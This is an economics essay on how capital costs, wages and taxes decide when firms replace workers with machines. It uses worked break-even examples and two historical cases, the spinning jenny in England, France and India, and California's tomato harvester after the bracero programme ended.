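# When machines become cheaper than workers: capital costs, wages and the order in which routine jobs are automated

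## How a firm compares a machine with a worker

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Many machines that work well find no buyers because a person does the same work for less. Economists who want to explain when a job is automated therefore track both the cost of machines and the cost of labour. Machines of a given ability tend to get cheaper as makers learn to build them, while labour tends to get more expensive as an economy grows. If both trends continue, machines eventually become cheaper than workers, and firms start to automate work that they could have automated years before.

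To compare a machine with a worker, a firm needs the yearly cost of each for the same piece of work, which is seldom a whole job. The machine's price is not its yearly cost, because the machine lasts for more than a year, and a worker costs the employer a good deal more than wages.

### Jobs, tasks and routine work

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguish it from a skill, which is something the worker is able to do. A job is a bundle of tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the example of a taxi driver, who drives the car, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, but the driver may still lose the job because few firms will keep a person in the car just to collect fares.

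Much of the research on automation starts from routine tasks, which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) define in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* as tasks that machines can do by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples include manual tasks, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, and mental ones, such as a bookkeeper's calculations. An easy or dull task is not necessarily routine in this sense. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing either, so both counted as nonroutine.

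Machines that learn from examples now drive taxis and read handwriting, though nobody has written out the rules for either task. Autor and his co-authors mentioned such software in a footnote, as something under development that had so far played little part. Their definition still describes a type of task well enough, but it no longer marks the limit of what machines can do.

A machine also doesn't have to do everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of the bank teller's functions, though they don't verify signatures or make polite conversation. A firm can also change the work to suit the machine. A robot that cannot find a part in a jumbled bin may manage if the part always arrives in the same position on a tray. The cost of the trays is then part of the cost of the machine.

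The same paper contains an early test of the idea that cost drives automation. In its model, the only thing that changes is the price of computing, which falls. The model predicts that industries with a lot of routine work will buy the most computers as the price drops and will then use less routine labour. US data for 1960 to 1998 fit this prediction. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest, while the shift in the 1960s was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the change took place within occupations, as one would expect if machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs. However, computers became better as well as cheaper over those decades, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

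### What an hour of work costs

The full labour cost of an hour of work is the sum of pay, payroll taxes, benefits such as health insurance and paid leave, and the expense of hiring and training. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), US private employers paid an average of $46.89 for each hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and salaries and $14.07 was benefits, including those the law requires. An employer who counted only wages would leave out 30% of this amount, as well as the expense of hiring and training, which the figures don't include.

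Hourly labor costs vary widely around the average. An hour of full-time work cost $54.00 and an hour of part-time work $25.20. Part-time work in leisure and hospitality, which includes hotels and restaurants, cost $17.21 an hour. A machine that costs $40,000 a year to own and run pays for itself if it replaces about 740 hours of work a year at $54.00 an hour, or about 2,320 hours at $17.21, which is more than one full-time employee works in a year.

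Machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs, so they often save only part of a worker's time. A saving of $36,000 a year might represent one low-paid worker or two-fifths of the time of someone who costs $90,000. In the second case, the firm gets the saving only if it can cut those hours or fill them with other useful work. Otherwise it pays for the machine and still pays for those hours.

### The yearly cost of a machine

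To see what a machine costs for a year, imagine that the firm buys it on 1 January for a price K and sells it on 31 December. The money in the machine has a cost, because the firm either borrowed it or could have earned interest on it elsewhere. Call the interest rate r. The machine also wears out a little, and loses a share d of its value. If new machines of the same kind have become cheaper in the meantime, by a share f, the used one loses that much again, since no buyer will ignore the price of a new one. Then there is m, the running costs: energy, maintenance and the wages of whoever supervises the machine. Together:

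yearly machine cost = K(r + d + f) + m

The firm buys the machine when K(r + d + f) is less than the full cost of the labour it replaces. The break-even point is where the two are equal. Economists call K(r + d + f) the user cost of capital, and some call it the rental cost because a leasing company would have to charge about that much to cover its expenses.

Here is an invented machine with a price of $100,000:

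| | New machines get 10% cheaper each year | Prices stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Interest (r = 8%) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Wear (d = 15%) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Fall in the price of new machines (f) | $10,000 | $0 |
| Running costs (m) | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Yearly machine cost | $40,000 | $30,000 |

Suppose the machine would save $36,000 of labour a year. The firm should buy it if machine prices are steady but not if they are falling by 10% a year, even though the machine, the worker and today's price are the same in both cases.

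(The sum is a slight approximation. After wear and the price fall the used machine would fetch 0.85 × 0.90 × $100,000, or $76,500, where the table implies $75,000. The true cost is therefore $38,500, still too much.)

Falling machine prices give a firm a reason to delay buying, but only for a time. After running costs, the machine saves $29,000 in its first year. If that saving shrinks by 15% a year as the machine wears out, the total savings are worth 29,000 / (0.08 + 0.15), or about $126,000, at 8% interest. A firm that buys today for $100,000 therefore comes out $26,000 ahead of one that never buys. A firm that waits a year gets the same machine for $90,000 and comes out $36,000 ahead, which is worth about $33,400 in today's money. Waiting is the better choice, even though buying today would be profitable. People who complain that firms are slow to adopt plainly profitable machines often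 leave out the gain from waiting.

The firm may not have to wait long. If the machine's price falls to $90,000, its yearly cost drops to $36,700. Suppose the yearly cost of labour meanwhile rises from $36,000 by 3.3%, the increase in private-industry compensation costs in the year to June 2026 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent over the year* (2026). Labour then costs about $37,200, so the firm buys the machine. If labour had stayed at $36,000, the firm would have waited another year.

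Official statisticians price capital in much the same way. The rental prices in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of Capital Inputs for the BLS Multifactor Productivity Measures* account for the rate of return, depreciation, changes in the asset's price and its tax treatment. Depreciation is hard to measure because most assets have no used market, or one with too few sales to give reliable prices. For most equipment, the national accounts estimate the depreciation rate with a rule of thumb, dividing 1.65 by the number of years the asset lasts. An eleven-year life gives the 15% in the example. If a firm measures depreciation from used prices instead, adding f counts the same loss twice, because the yearly drop in a used machine's price already reflects both wear and cheaper new models.

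### Why the same machine spreads in one country and not in another

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built this comparison into a model of whole economies, in which inventions save labour but need more capital. Only countries with high productivity adopt these inventions, and doing so widens their lead over the rest.

In Nakamura and Zeira's model, producers use a machine for a task only if Rk ≤ w, where k is the capital the machine requires, w is the wage of the worker it replaces, and R is one plus the interest rate. The machine lasts one period, so the firm has to earn back its full price plus interest in that time. This is the break-even rule with 100% depreciation, constant machine prices and no running costs.

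Firms will buy the $40,000-a-year machine in a rich country where the labour it would replace costs $60,000 a year. In a poor country where that labour costs $12,000, firms can order the same machine but will not buy it until its price falls from $100,000 to about $15,000. Meanwhile, the machine helps workers in the rich country produce more, so their wages rise and the next, more expensive machine becomes worth buying.

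In *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira (2005) models how high wages lead firms to adopt machines, which raise wages further. This process can sustain growth indefinitely in an economy that starts out productive enough, but it never begins in one that starts out too poor. In this model, a firm adopts a machine when the wage divided by the cost of capital is at least as large as the extra capital the machine needs for each worker it replaces. Only the extra capital counts because manual workers also use tools and floor space, so a firm should subtract the cost of any it no longer needs from the cost of the machine.

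Nakamura and Zeira concede that the 1998 model implies that workers' share of national income shrinks to zero in the long run, and that it attributes all growth to more capital and labour and none to better methods. Neither fits the historical record, but both faults concern the long run, and the adoption condition for a single firm does not depend on them. Economists still build on the model. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces today's standard model of automation, in which firms assign each task to people or to capital, back to Zeira's paper.

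Testing the condition is a harder problem. Rich countries have high wages, but they also have steady electricity, trained mechanics and banks that lend, so machines would have spread to much the same places even if wages had little to do with it. A test requires cases in which the cost of labour changed and these other factors did not.

### Why wages rise in jobs that have not changed

The cost of labour can rise even in jobs where workers have not become more productive. The American economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's lifetime, but no one would become a violinist today for the wages of the 1820s. As factories become more productive, they can pay more, and other employers have to raise wages too or lose their staff. Work in which productivity doesn't improve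 therefore becomes more expensive relative to everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Zeira reaches a similar result in a different way. The economy needs the goods made by machines and the goods made by workers together, so when machines produce more of the first kind, the labour that makes the second becomes more valuable and wages in the unmechanised jobs rise.

The break-even point depends on the labour cost per unit of work, not the wage alone. If wages double, that cost doubles when output per worker stays the same, but does not change when output doubles too. The pressure to automate therefore grows most in jobs where output per worker has risen least. If wages elsewhere keep rising, an office cleaner's work can become worth automating even though neither the cleaner nor the machine has improved. It is not certain that wages will keep rising once machines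 do much of the work.

### Interest rates and taxes

The interest rate mainly affects the cost of the machine, because a firm pays for the machine in advance and for labour as the work gets done. A fall in the rate from 12% to 4% cuts the annual cost of the hypothetical machine from $44,000 to $36,000, which brings the firm to its break-even point with no change in technology or wages. The rate matters most for machines that last. If a machine loses only 5% of its value a year to wear and machine prices are steady, most of its capital cost is interest. The rate makes less difference for computing equipment, which loses value quickly.

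To account for taxes, the standard formula, as given in *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, multiplies the capital part of the cost by (1 − ζ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate on profits and ζ is the share of the machine's price that the firm recovers through tax relief. Firms deduct wages from taxable profit as they pay them. If they can also deduct the whole price of a machine in the first year, ζ equals τ, the multiplier is 1, and the tax on profits does not affect the choice between machine and worker. If they have to spread the deduction over many years, it is worth less to them and the multiplier rises above 1. With a 21% tax, and deductions worth 80 cents today for each dollar of the price, the multiplier is about 1.05, which adds about $1,750 to the yearly cost of the machine in the invented example.

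In 2025 the United States made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the effective tax on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% of the return on a new investment. For packaged software, the rate fell from 20.2% to 1.8%. When a company borrows to buy equipment, it also deducts the interest, so the rate is now −21.2%, which amounts to a subsidy.

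These changes shift the break-even point only a little, because a tax on the return affects just one part of what a machine costs. The Congressional Research Service finds that the user cost of business assets as a whole fell by 2.3%. For the hypothetical machine, a fall of that size would be about $760 a year, compared with the $10,000 from falling prices.

The US taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the rate on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, down from about 20% in 2000. The gap is wider in dollars than in percentages, because the labour tax applies to all of a worker's pay and the capital tax only to the return after depreciation. When a machine and a worker cost a firm almost the same, the tax difference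 alone may lead it to automate the task. The firm then gains almost nothing, while the worker may lose a job. In the paper's model, a better balance of taxes would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. Those figures depend heavily on how strongly saving and the supply of labour respond to taxes, which economists know only roughly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked an MIT report that made a similar case (ITIF, 2020). It disputed the comparison of the two tax rates and argued that a higher tax on machinery would hold back wages. Acemoglu and colleagues, who measured the tax gap, cite some evidence on ITIF's side. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared US counties under an earlier tax break for equipment. In the counties that stood to gain more from it, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2%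 relative to the others, and wages did not change. A tax break of this kind lowers the price of all equipment, including the vans and drills that a firm buys for new workers to use.

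## The spinning jenny in England, France and India

In the late eighteenth century, women in England, France and India spun cotton by hand on a wheel. English spinners earned more than French spinners and much more than Indian ones. After the spinning jenny, a cheap machine for the job, came into use around 1770, English spinners soon bought thousands. The jenny was also available in France, but most spinners there kept their wheels. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that only England had labour expensive enough, relative to machines, to make them worth buying, and that this is why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

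### The machine and its price

To make yarn on a wheel, a woman drew out a loose strand of cotton with her left hand, let the turning spindle twist it, and wound the finished length onto the spindle. She could spin only one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built a machine in which one wheel turned a whole row of spindles, while a sliding bar with clamps drew out all the strands together. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard in homes.

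Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, concludes that a 24-spindle jenny roughly tripled a woman's output per hour compared with a single-spindle wheel. Merchants paid spinners by the weight or length of yarn, so he estimates the gain from their earnings. Women who petitioned in 1780 said they had been making 8 to 10 shillings a week on 24-spindle jennies, compared with 3 to 5 shillings for full-time work at a wheel. Allen also tries assuming that output doubled or quadrupled.

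In England, a spinning wheel cost a shilling or less and a jenny about 70 shillings (840 pence), which was 134 days' pay for a spinner earning 6¼ pence a day. In France, a jenny cost about 2,800 sous, or 311 days' pay for a spinner earning 9 sous a day. Both jenny prices are guesses, because Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them.

Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories that received state aid. Ignorance of the machine can't explain the difference, because John Holker, an English exile who inspected manufactures for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny in 1771, and the French copied it in Normandy. Bengal alone spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year, but India is a weaker comparison because there is no record that anyone there considered the machine.

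### Allen's rate of return

Allen asks what rate of interest a spinner would earn on the money she put into a jenny. The rate is the r that solves

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, with ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Here J is the price of the jenny, w a full day's pay, m the yearly cost of maintenance and ΔL the number of days of work saved in a year. The sum runs over each year t of the machine's life. Y is the number of working days in a year, D the share of each day that the woman spent spinning, and P her output per hour on the jenny as a multiple of her output on the wheel.

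| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny (J) | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's pay (w) | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Yearly maintenance (m) | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Life of the jenny | 10 years | 10 years |
| Full days of spinning a year (Y × D) | 100 | 100 |
| Output against a wheel (P) | 3 | 3 |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

The calculation assumes 100 days of spinning a year, or 40% of a 250-day working year, because many women fitted spinning around children and farm work. Allen (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny*, expresses the same assumption as 100 pounds of yarn a year, at a pound a day. Because eighteenth-century records are lacking, the estimates of the jenny's working life and maintenance cost come from a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s.

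Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so the jenny was a very good buy in England but a poor one in France. For India, Allen calculates a return of −5.2%, but he had no figures for the price of a jenny or for women's wages there. He estimated the price from the general cost of capital goods and assumed that women earned half as much as men.

The same figures fit the break-even rule. At 15% interest over ten years, and including maintenance, a jenny cost the equivalent of 40 days of a spinner's wages each year in England and 93 days in France. It saved 67 days of work a year in both countries, so it saved more than it cost in England but not in France.

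Allen estimates that Hargreaves and his backer spent no more than £500 developing the jenny. He argues that this money was worth spending only in England, because nobody in France or India would have wanted to use the machine.

### How much of the gap is due to wages

The jenny looks like a test of wages alone, but the price of the machine differed too. At the exchange rate Allen uses, 6¼ pence was worth 12½ sous, so the English spinner earned 39% more than the French one. The French jenny cost 67% more than the English one. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

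| Change to Allen's main case | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 2.5% |
| The jenny doubles output instead of tripling it | 24% | −8.2% |
| The woman spins for 125 full days a year instead of 100 | 51% | 11% |
| She earns the other country's wage | 22% | 15% |
| She pays the other country's price for the jenny | 15% | 22% |

The difference in the price of a jenny between England and France mattered more than the difference in wages. An English spinner paid French wages would still have earned a 22% return on a jenny, comfortably more than she could have earned on other investments. A French spinner would have earned the same return if she could have bought a jenny at the English price.

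Allen can fairly answer that his theory concerns wages relative to the cost of capital, which includes the price of machines. But machines take labour to build, and wages make up half of Allen's own index of capital costs, so low French wages should have made jennies cheaper in France. Perhaps they were expensive because few French workshops knew how to build them. If so, slow adoption partly caused the high price, so the price can't fully explain the slow adoption.

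### An idle machine

In *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) dispute a different assumption in Allen's calculation, that the spinner makes no more yarn after she buys the jenny than before. She finishes her 100 days of work in 33 and leaves the machine idle for the rest of the year. If she instead keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139% in England and 54% in France. The jenny is then profitable in both countries, and relative prices no longer explain why the French did without it.

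This version assumes that the spinner can sell all the extra yarn at the old price. On the same figures, a French spinner would still earn 15% on the jenny if the price fell by a little over a third. Pay for spinning did fall in England, from 8–10 pence a day to 6¼ pence by the late 1780s, and Allen thinks machines may have been one reason. A spinner who expected a fall of that size would have been much less sure of profiting from a jenny in France.

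In a later paper, *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) agrees that holding hours constant is more realistic than holding output constant. But he says the jenny was still unprofitable in France once the other steps in making yarn are included. By his estimate, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of work by hand: 0.20 to clean the cotton, 0.80 to card it (comb it into a loose strand), 1.00 to spin it and 0.07 to wind it on a reel. The jenny tripled the speed of spinning but didn't speed up the other steps, so a woman who did everything herself made only 48% more yarn in the same time.

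If her 100 days have to cover all four steps, she earns a return of about 22% in England and never recovers the price of the jenny in France. The strength of this reply depends on the number of days she works. To produce the 100 pounds a year that Allen first assumed, she would have to work 207 days across all four steps. If she already worked that many days and continued to do so after buying the jenny, her return in France would be about 17%, slightly better than on other investments.

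The result for France depends heavily on how much the jenny was used. Even under Allen's original method, with output fixed, a French household that spun for 140 days a year would have broken even, and neighbours could have shared a machine. A workshop that ran a jenny all year should have earned a return of about 42% on the same figures. Yet France had few such workshops, and the state was supporting most of them, so something the calculation leaves out must have held them back.

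Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2014), in *The spinning jenny and the guillotine*, suggest that France had few jennies because of the size of its market. A machine with a high upfront cost pays for itself only if its owner can sell enough of what it makes, and sales depended on how much income people had and how evenly it was spread. This fits the low French adoption better than wages alone do.

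### What English spinners earned

The other main objection is that English spinners earned less than Allen estimated. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' pay, most of them from the accounts of merchants, workhouses and charities. Most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. Allen had put full-time earnings at 8 pence a day in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s, relying on earlier historians who drew largely on pamphleteers and travellers. Humphries and Schneider also found that a typical spinner made about 2.5 pounds of yarn a week, far less than a pound a day. Most of their evidence is for wool and flax, with only a handful of records for cotton.

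Allen replies that the low earnings are those of part-time workers. His model has always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, which reduces full-time earnings of 8 pence to 3.2 pence, close to what Humphries and Schneider found for the years after 1730. He adds that spinning schools and workhouses took in people who were bad at spinning or could not support themselves. For cotton, he offers two new sources. A history of the trade from 1823 puts the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence, which he divides by a servant's daily pay to get 1.09 days of work per pound. A US government survey of 1899 implies 1.15 days.

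The first of these assumes part of what Allen needs to prove, since dividing by a servant's wage yields a day's work only if spinners earned as much as servants. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, point out that the number of helpers a weaver needed, given in the same history, implies only 0.57 pounds per spinner per day. They doubt that the American officials could have found many people in 1899 who had spun cotton by hand for a living. In Humphries and Schneider's own records, married women, who should have been the part-timers, produced at most 10% less than single women. They think many spinners worked full days when there was cotton or wool to spin and did other work when there was not.

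In Allen's formula, however, the jenny can be a good investment even when daily pay is low. At 3½ pence a day, the English return drops to 12% if the spinner works 100 days a year, which is too low to be worth the trouble. If she works 250 days, the return is 59%, because the machine then saves 167 days of work. A spinner who made 2.5 pounds of yarn a week all year would produce 104 pounds, almost the same amount as Allen's part-timer makes in 100 days. If merchants paid both women the same rate per pound, the women would gain equally from a jenny, however long each worked.

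The rate per pound is therefore a better guide than the daily wage to whether a jenny was worth buying. For someone who spins 100 pounds a year, the English jenny returns 15% when the rate is about 3.8 pence. Humphries and Schneider report that most rates lay between 3 and 8 pence, so the jenny would have been profitable for many English spinners, including some very poor ones.

### Adoption and invention

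The wage gap explains part of the difference in adoption. A jenny cost an English spinner far fewer days' pay than it cost a French spinner, and the English return is higher under every set of assumptions that Allen or his critics try. The claim that the jenny was a bad investment in France is much less certain, because it depends on how many days a household used it, who did the carding and why French jennies cost so much. Allen also takes both his English and French wages from the same English traveller, Arthur Young, so new archival work on French pay could change the comparison.

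The case that high wages explain the jenny's invention is weaker. Allen's figures show that the jenny was worth developing: after the yearly cost of the machine, about 730 jennies in use for one year would have saved enough labour to cover the £500 development cost. But Hargreaves received little of this saving. He had sold some jennies before he patented the design, and his lawyer advised him that he would lose in court. Allen also recognises that high wages were not enough. The Dutch had high wages too, but they had no cotton industry in which to use a jenny.

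Wages do not explain the timing of the spinning inventions either. Allen once matched them to a peak in spinners' pay of 12 pence a day, but he left that figure out of his 2018 comparison. Humphries and Schneider note that the rest of his series is flat from 1750 to 1779, and their own records show no jump around 1760 in daily pay or in the rate per pound. Merchants who needed more yarn could send wool or flax to more villages, or import yarn from Ireland, without paying more. Humphries and Schneider speculate that inventors may instead have wanted yarn that was more even, or machines that let children produce as much as adults. Allen has a good answer to the part about cheap labour, because the women who worked the first jennies replaced other women, so lower pay for spinners meant smaller savings from replacing them.

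## The tomato harvest after Mexican guest workers were excluded

On 31 December 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers north each year for seasonal farm work. Growers suddenly lost much of their cheap labour, while machine prices, electricity supplies and banks changed little. The case is therefore a better test of the cost comparison than the spinning jenny, because both wages and the jenny's price differed between England and France. By 1970 California's growers of canning tomatoes had replaced nearly all their hand pickers with machines. Growers of crops without a harvesting machine mostly produced less.

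### The programme and its end

The bracero programme began in 1942 as a wartime measure and grew until it supplied almost half a million workers a year, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration required growers to offer braceros at least the statewide average wage, which in some districts was well above the local rate. The Johnson administration then ended the programme.

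The government excluded Mexican guest workers to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers, and most politicians were certain this would work. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that by extending the guest-worker programme it had in effect voted for "repealing the law of gravity".

### What happened to farm wages

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, checked whether farm wages rose after the braceros were excluded. They used government and presidential archives to count the braceros in each state, then compared states that had relied heavily on them with states that had not. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas. Other states had a few, and 23 had none.

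Their main calculation is

outcome = state effect + period effect + γ × (bracero share in 1955, counted only after exclusion)

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes national trends and seasons. γ is the remaining change in wages associated with losing braceros. It measures the effect of exclusion only if wages in all these states would otherwise have moved in parallel.

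Clemens and colleagues calculate that, in a state where braceros did 30% of seasonal work, wages should have risen by about 12% if growers had not changed how they farmed, and by about 3% if growers had only bought more of the equipment they already used. Their estimate for such a state is a fall of 2.5%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. According to the NBER Digest (2017), real farm wages rose between 1964 and 1969 by roughly 14% both in states that lost many braceros and in states that lost a few, and by about 21% in states that had none.

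Employment of American seasonal workers did not measurably rise either. This result is less precise in percentage terms, and a gain of nearly a quarter in the 30% state would fit the data. In head counts, however, the estimates allow for at most about 5,000 extra American workers in that state, while the average heavily exposed state lost tens of thousands of braceros.

Few of the excluded Mexican workers seem to have come back without papers. Clemens and colleagues found that more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and that arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years.

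### How a machine can hold wages down

Clemens and colleagues propose an explanation that follows from the break-even rule. Suppose that picking by hand and picking by machine cost the same when pickers earn $1.20 an hour. If pickers become scarce and the wage starts to rise above $1.20, some growers switch to machines and need fewer pickers, so the wage falls back to $1.20. The loss of workers therefore leads to more machines instead of higher pay.

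The ceiling on the wage holds only while some growers still pick by hand, and only if growers switch to machines quickly. Where no machine exists, the wage can rise further, until growers do better by planting something else or leaving the land idle. The model therefore predicts more machines in some crops and smaller harvests in others.

### The harvester and its tomato

California tomato growers employed more braceros than growers of any other crop in the state. Before the mechanical harvester, a crew of 30 good workers picked about 75 tons a day into wooden boxes, going over the same field several times because the fruit ripened unevenly (Miyao and Hartsough 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*).

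In 1949 Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer there, set out to build a machine that would harvest tomatoes in one pass. It would cut the whole plant at the ground, shake off the fruit and carry it on belts past workers riding on the machine, who would throw out the bad tomatoes. The tomatoes were the main obstacle. Some burst when the blades hit them, some would not come off the vine, and others got through the machine intact but collapsed under the weight of fruit in the bin. Colleagues laughed at the project for nearly a decade, according to de la Peña (2013). Hanna stopped selecting for flavour and looked for plants that could withstand the machine. In 1959 the two men found one, the VF-145, an oval tomato with a thick skin.

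A local manufacturer, Blackwelder, showed the first commercial harvester in 1960. With more than a dozen sorters riding on it, the machine brought in 75 tons a day, as much as 30 pickers working by hand. Geisseler and Horwath's *Production of Processing Tomatoes in California* puts the labour at 5.3 hours a ton by hand and 2.9 hours with an early harvester. The automation was partial because people still sorted the tomatoes. Electronic sorters later took over much of that work, and by 1990 a ton needed only 0.4 hours of labour.

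For several years hardly anyone bought the machine. The table combines figures from Geisseler and Horwath, de la Peña, The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) and Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016).

| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of crop picked by machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% | The Henry Ford |
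| 1963 | about 60 | 1% | de la Peña |
| 1964 | – | 3% | Geisseler and Horwath |
| 1965 | 232 to 250 | 20% to 25% | The Henry Ford; Vegetable Growers News |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% | The Henry Ford |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 95% | de la Peña |
| 1970 | – | almost 100% | Geisseler and Horwath |

The figures for 1966 look doubtful. California produced 3.1 million tons that year, according to USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007), so each of the 512 machines would have had to pick about 4,300 tons to reach the reported share. An advertisement of the time called 4,290 tons from one machine "amazing". Either the share was lower or there were more machines, but machine harvesting clearly jumped between 1964 and 1968.

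The tomato harvest fell by 18% in 1965, and the price growers received rose from $25.30 to $35.40 a ton. By 1966 the harvest was larger than it had been in 1964.

### Was the harvester worth buying?

A rough calculation suggests that the harvester was close to breaking even. Time's *Agriculture* mentions a grower who part-owned two harvesters priced at $22,000 each. An early machine could pick about 100 acres, or 2,000 tons, a season. Saving 2.4 hours a ton, it would save 4,800 hours of work a season. With interest at 8% and wear at 15%, as in the invented example earlier, the machine cost $5,060 a year before fuel and repairs, or $1.05 for each hour saved. Farm workers then earned around a dollar an hour. A modest rise in the cost of pickers, or the fear of having none in August, could have persuaded growers to buy a harvester.

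The cost of each hour saved depends heavily on the machine's price and how much it is used. De la Peña gives prices of $50,000 to $200,000, perhaps for later or larger models. At $50,000, each hour saved would have cost $2.40, and few growers would have bought the machine. A grower who picked 4,290 tons with the $22,000 machine paid only about 49 cents per hour saved. Large farms therefore gained most, and the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82% by 1971.

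Farm size also complicates Clemens and colleagues' comparison with Ohio, which had almost no braceros and saw no sudden switch to the harvester after 1964. Midwestern growers mostly planted small fields, where a harvester often didn't pay for itself, as Geisseler and Horwath note. Ohio growers might therefore have been slow to buy harvesters even if they had lost thousands of pickers.

The machine was also improving. In the first year of mass production nearly every harvester went back to the maker for repairs, so some growers would probably have waited until about 1965 anyway. Even so, growers would very probably have switched more slowly if braceros had kept coming. Members of Congress from the states that used braceros supported the programme to the end, which suggests that growers did not let it die because they had machines.

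### Crops that had no machine

Cotton growers, like tomato growers, could buy a harvester, and sugar beet growers could mechanise part of the work. No comparable machine was available for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus or melons. Clemens and colleagues tracked production of all of these crops except melons. Tomato and cotton production in states that had employed braceros dipped briefly after 1964, relative to states without them. Production of five of the six crops without machines fell substantially and stayed low.

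Wise (1974), in *The Effect of the Bracero on Agricultural Production in California*, estimated that wages in winter melon growing rose by 67% after the guest workers were excluded, while acreage fell by 26% and production by 23%, according to the summary in Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017). Employment of American workers rose about two and a half times, but total employment fell by 22%. Melon prices rose by only 6%, so growers had little prospect of passing on the higher wages.

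These figures and the finding that farm wages did not rise can both be right, because Clemens and colleagues used statewide averages, in which a sharp rise in one small crop could easily go unnoticed. In melons, at least, the politicians who expected exclusion to raise wages seem to have been correct, though they had not allowed for how much less work there would be.

Farmers could also mechanize a crop later. In Michigan, the acreage of pickling cucumbers fell in 1965 and 1966, then grew in 1967 as farmers adopted a mechanical harvester.

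### Adopting a machine and inventing one

The tomato growers of 1965 adopted a machine that already existed, but expensive labour may also lead people to invent machines. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In 1962, the historian H. J. Habakkuk applied this idea to the nineteenth-century United States. He argued that labour was scarcer there than in Britain, so American manufacturers had more reason to replace it with machines, and technology advanced faster. Allen explains the spinning jenny in a similar way.

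The tomato harvester only partly supports Hicks, because the prospect of scarce labour helped get the machine finished but doesn't explain why Hanna and Lorenzen started it. They began while braceros were plentiful and worked for years with little money. The industry gave them its full support at the end of the 1950s, when growers realised that the bracero programme would not last.

Theory also leaves open whether scarce labour encourages new technology. Scarcity makes it more valuable to save an hour of work, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new tool. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, shows that the outcome depends on how technology changes the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more hour of work. If output is Y(L, θ), where L is labour and θ is the level of technology, scarcity encourages new technology when better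 technology lowers that marginal product (∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0) and discourages it when better technology raises it (∂²Y/∂L∂θ > 0).

The harvester fits the first case, because an extra picker adds little once a machine is picking the field. A new fertiliser fits the second, because each worker then brings in a bigger crop. A draft of *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2020) explains how wages affect an inventor's incentive to develop a labour-saving machine. Nobody will pay more for the machine than the wages it saves, so when wages are low the inventor must sell it at a low price and may not recover the cost of development. When wages rise, the maximum price rises too.

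San (2021) then tests the idea on 16 crops. In 1964, foreigners, nearly all of them Mexican, did between 2% (tobacco) and 55% (lettuce) of the seasonal work. San searched the text of US patents for harvesting and mowing machinery from 1948 to 1985 and assigned each of 2,563 patents to the first crop it named. After the programme ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labour was associated with 3.3% more patents a year. For a crop whose foreign share was one standard deviation (16 points) higher, this means about 71% more patents, or nearly three more a year where the average had been four.

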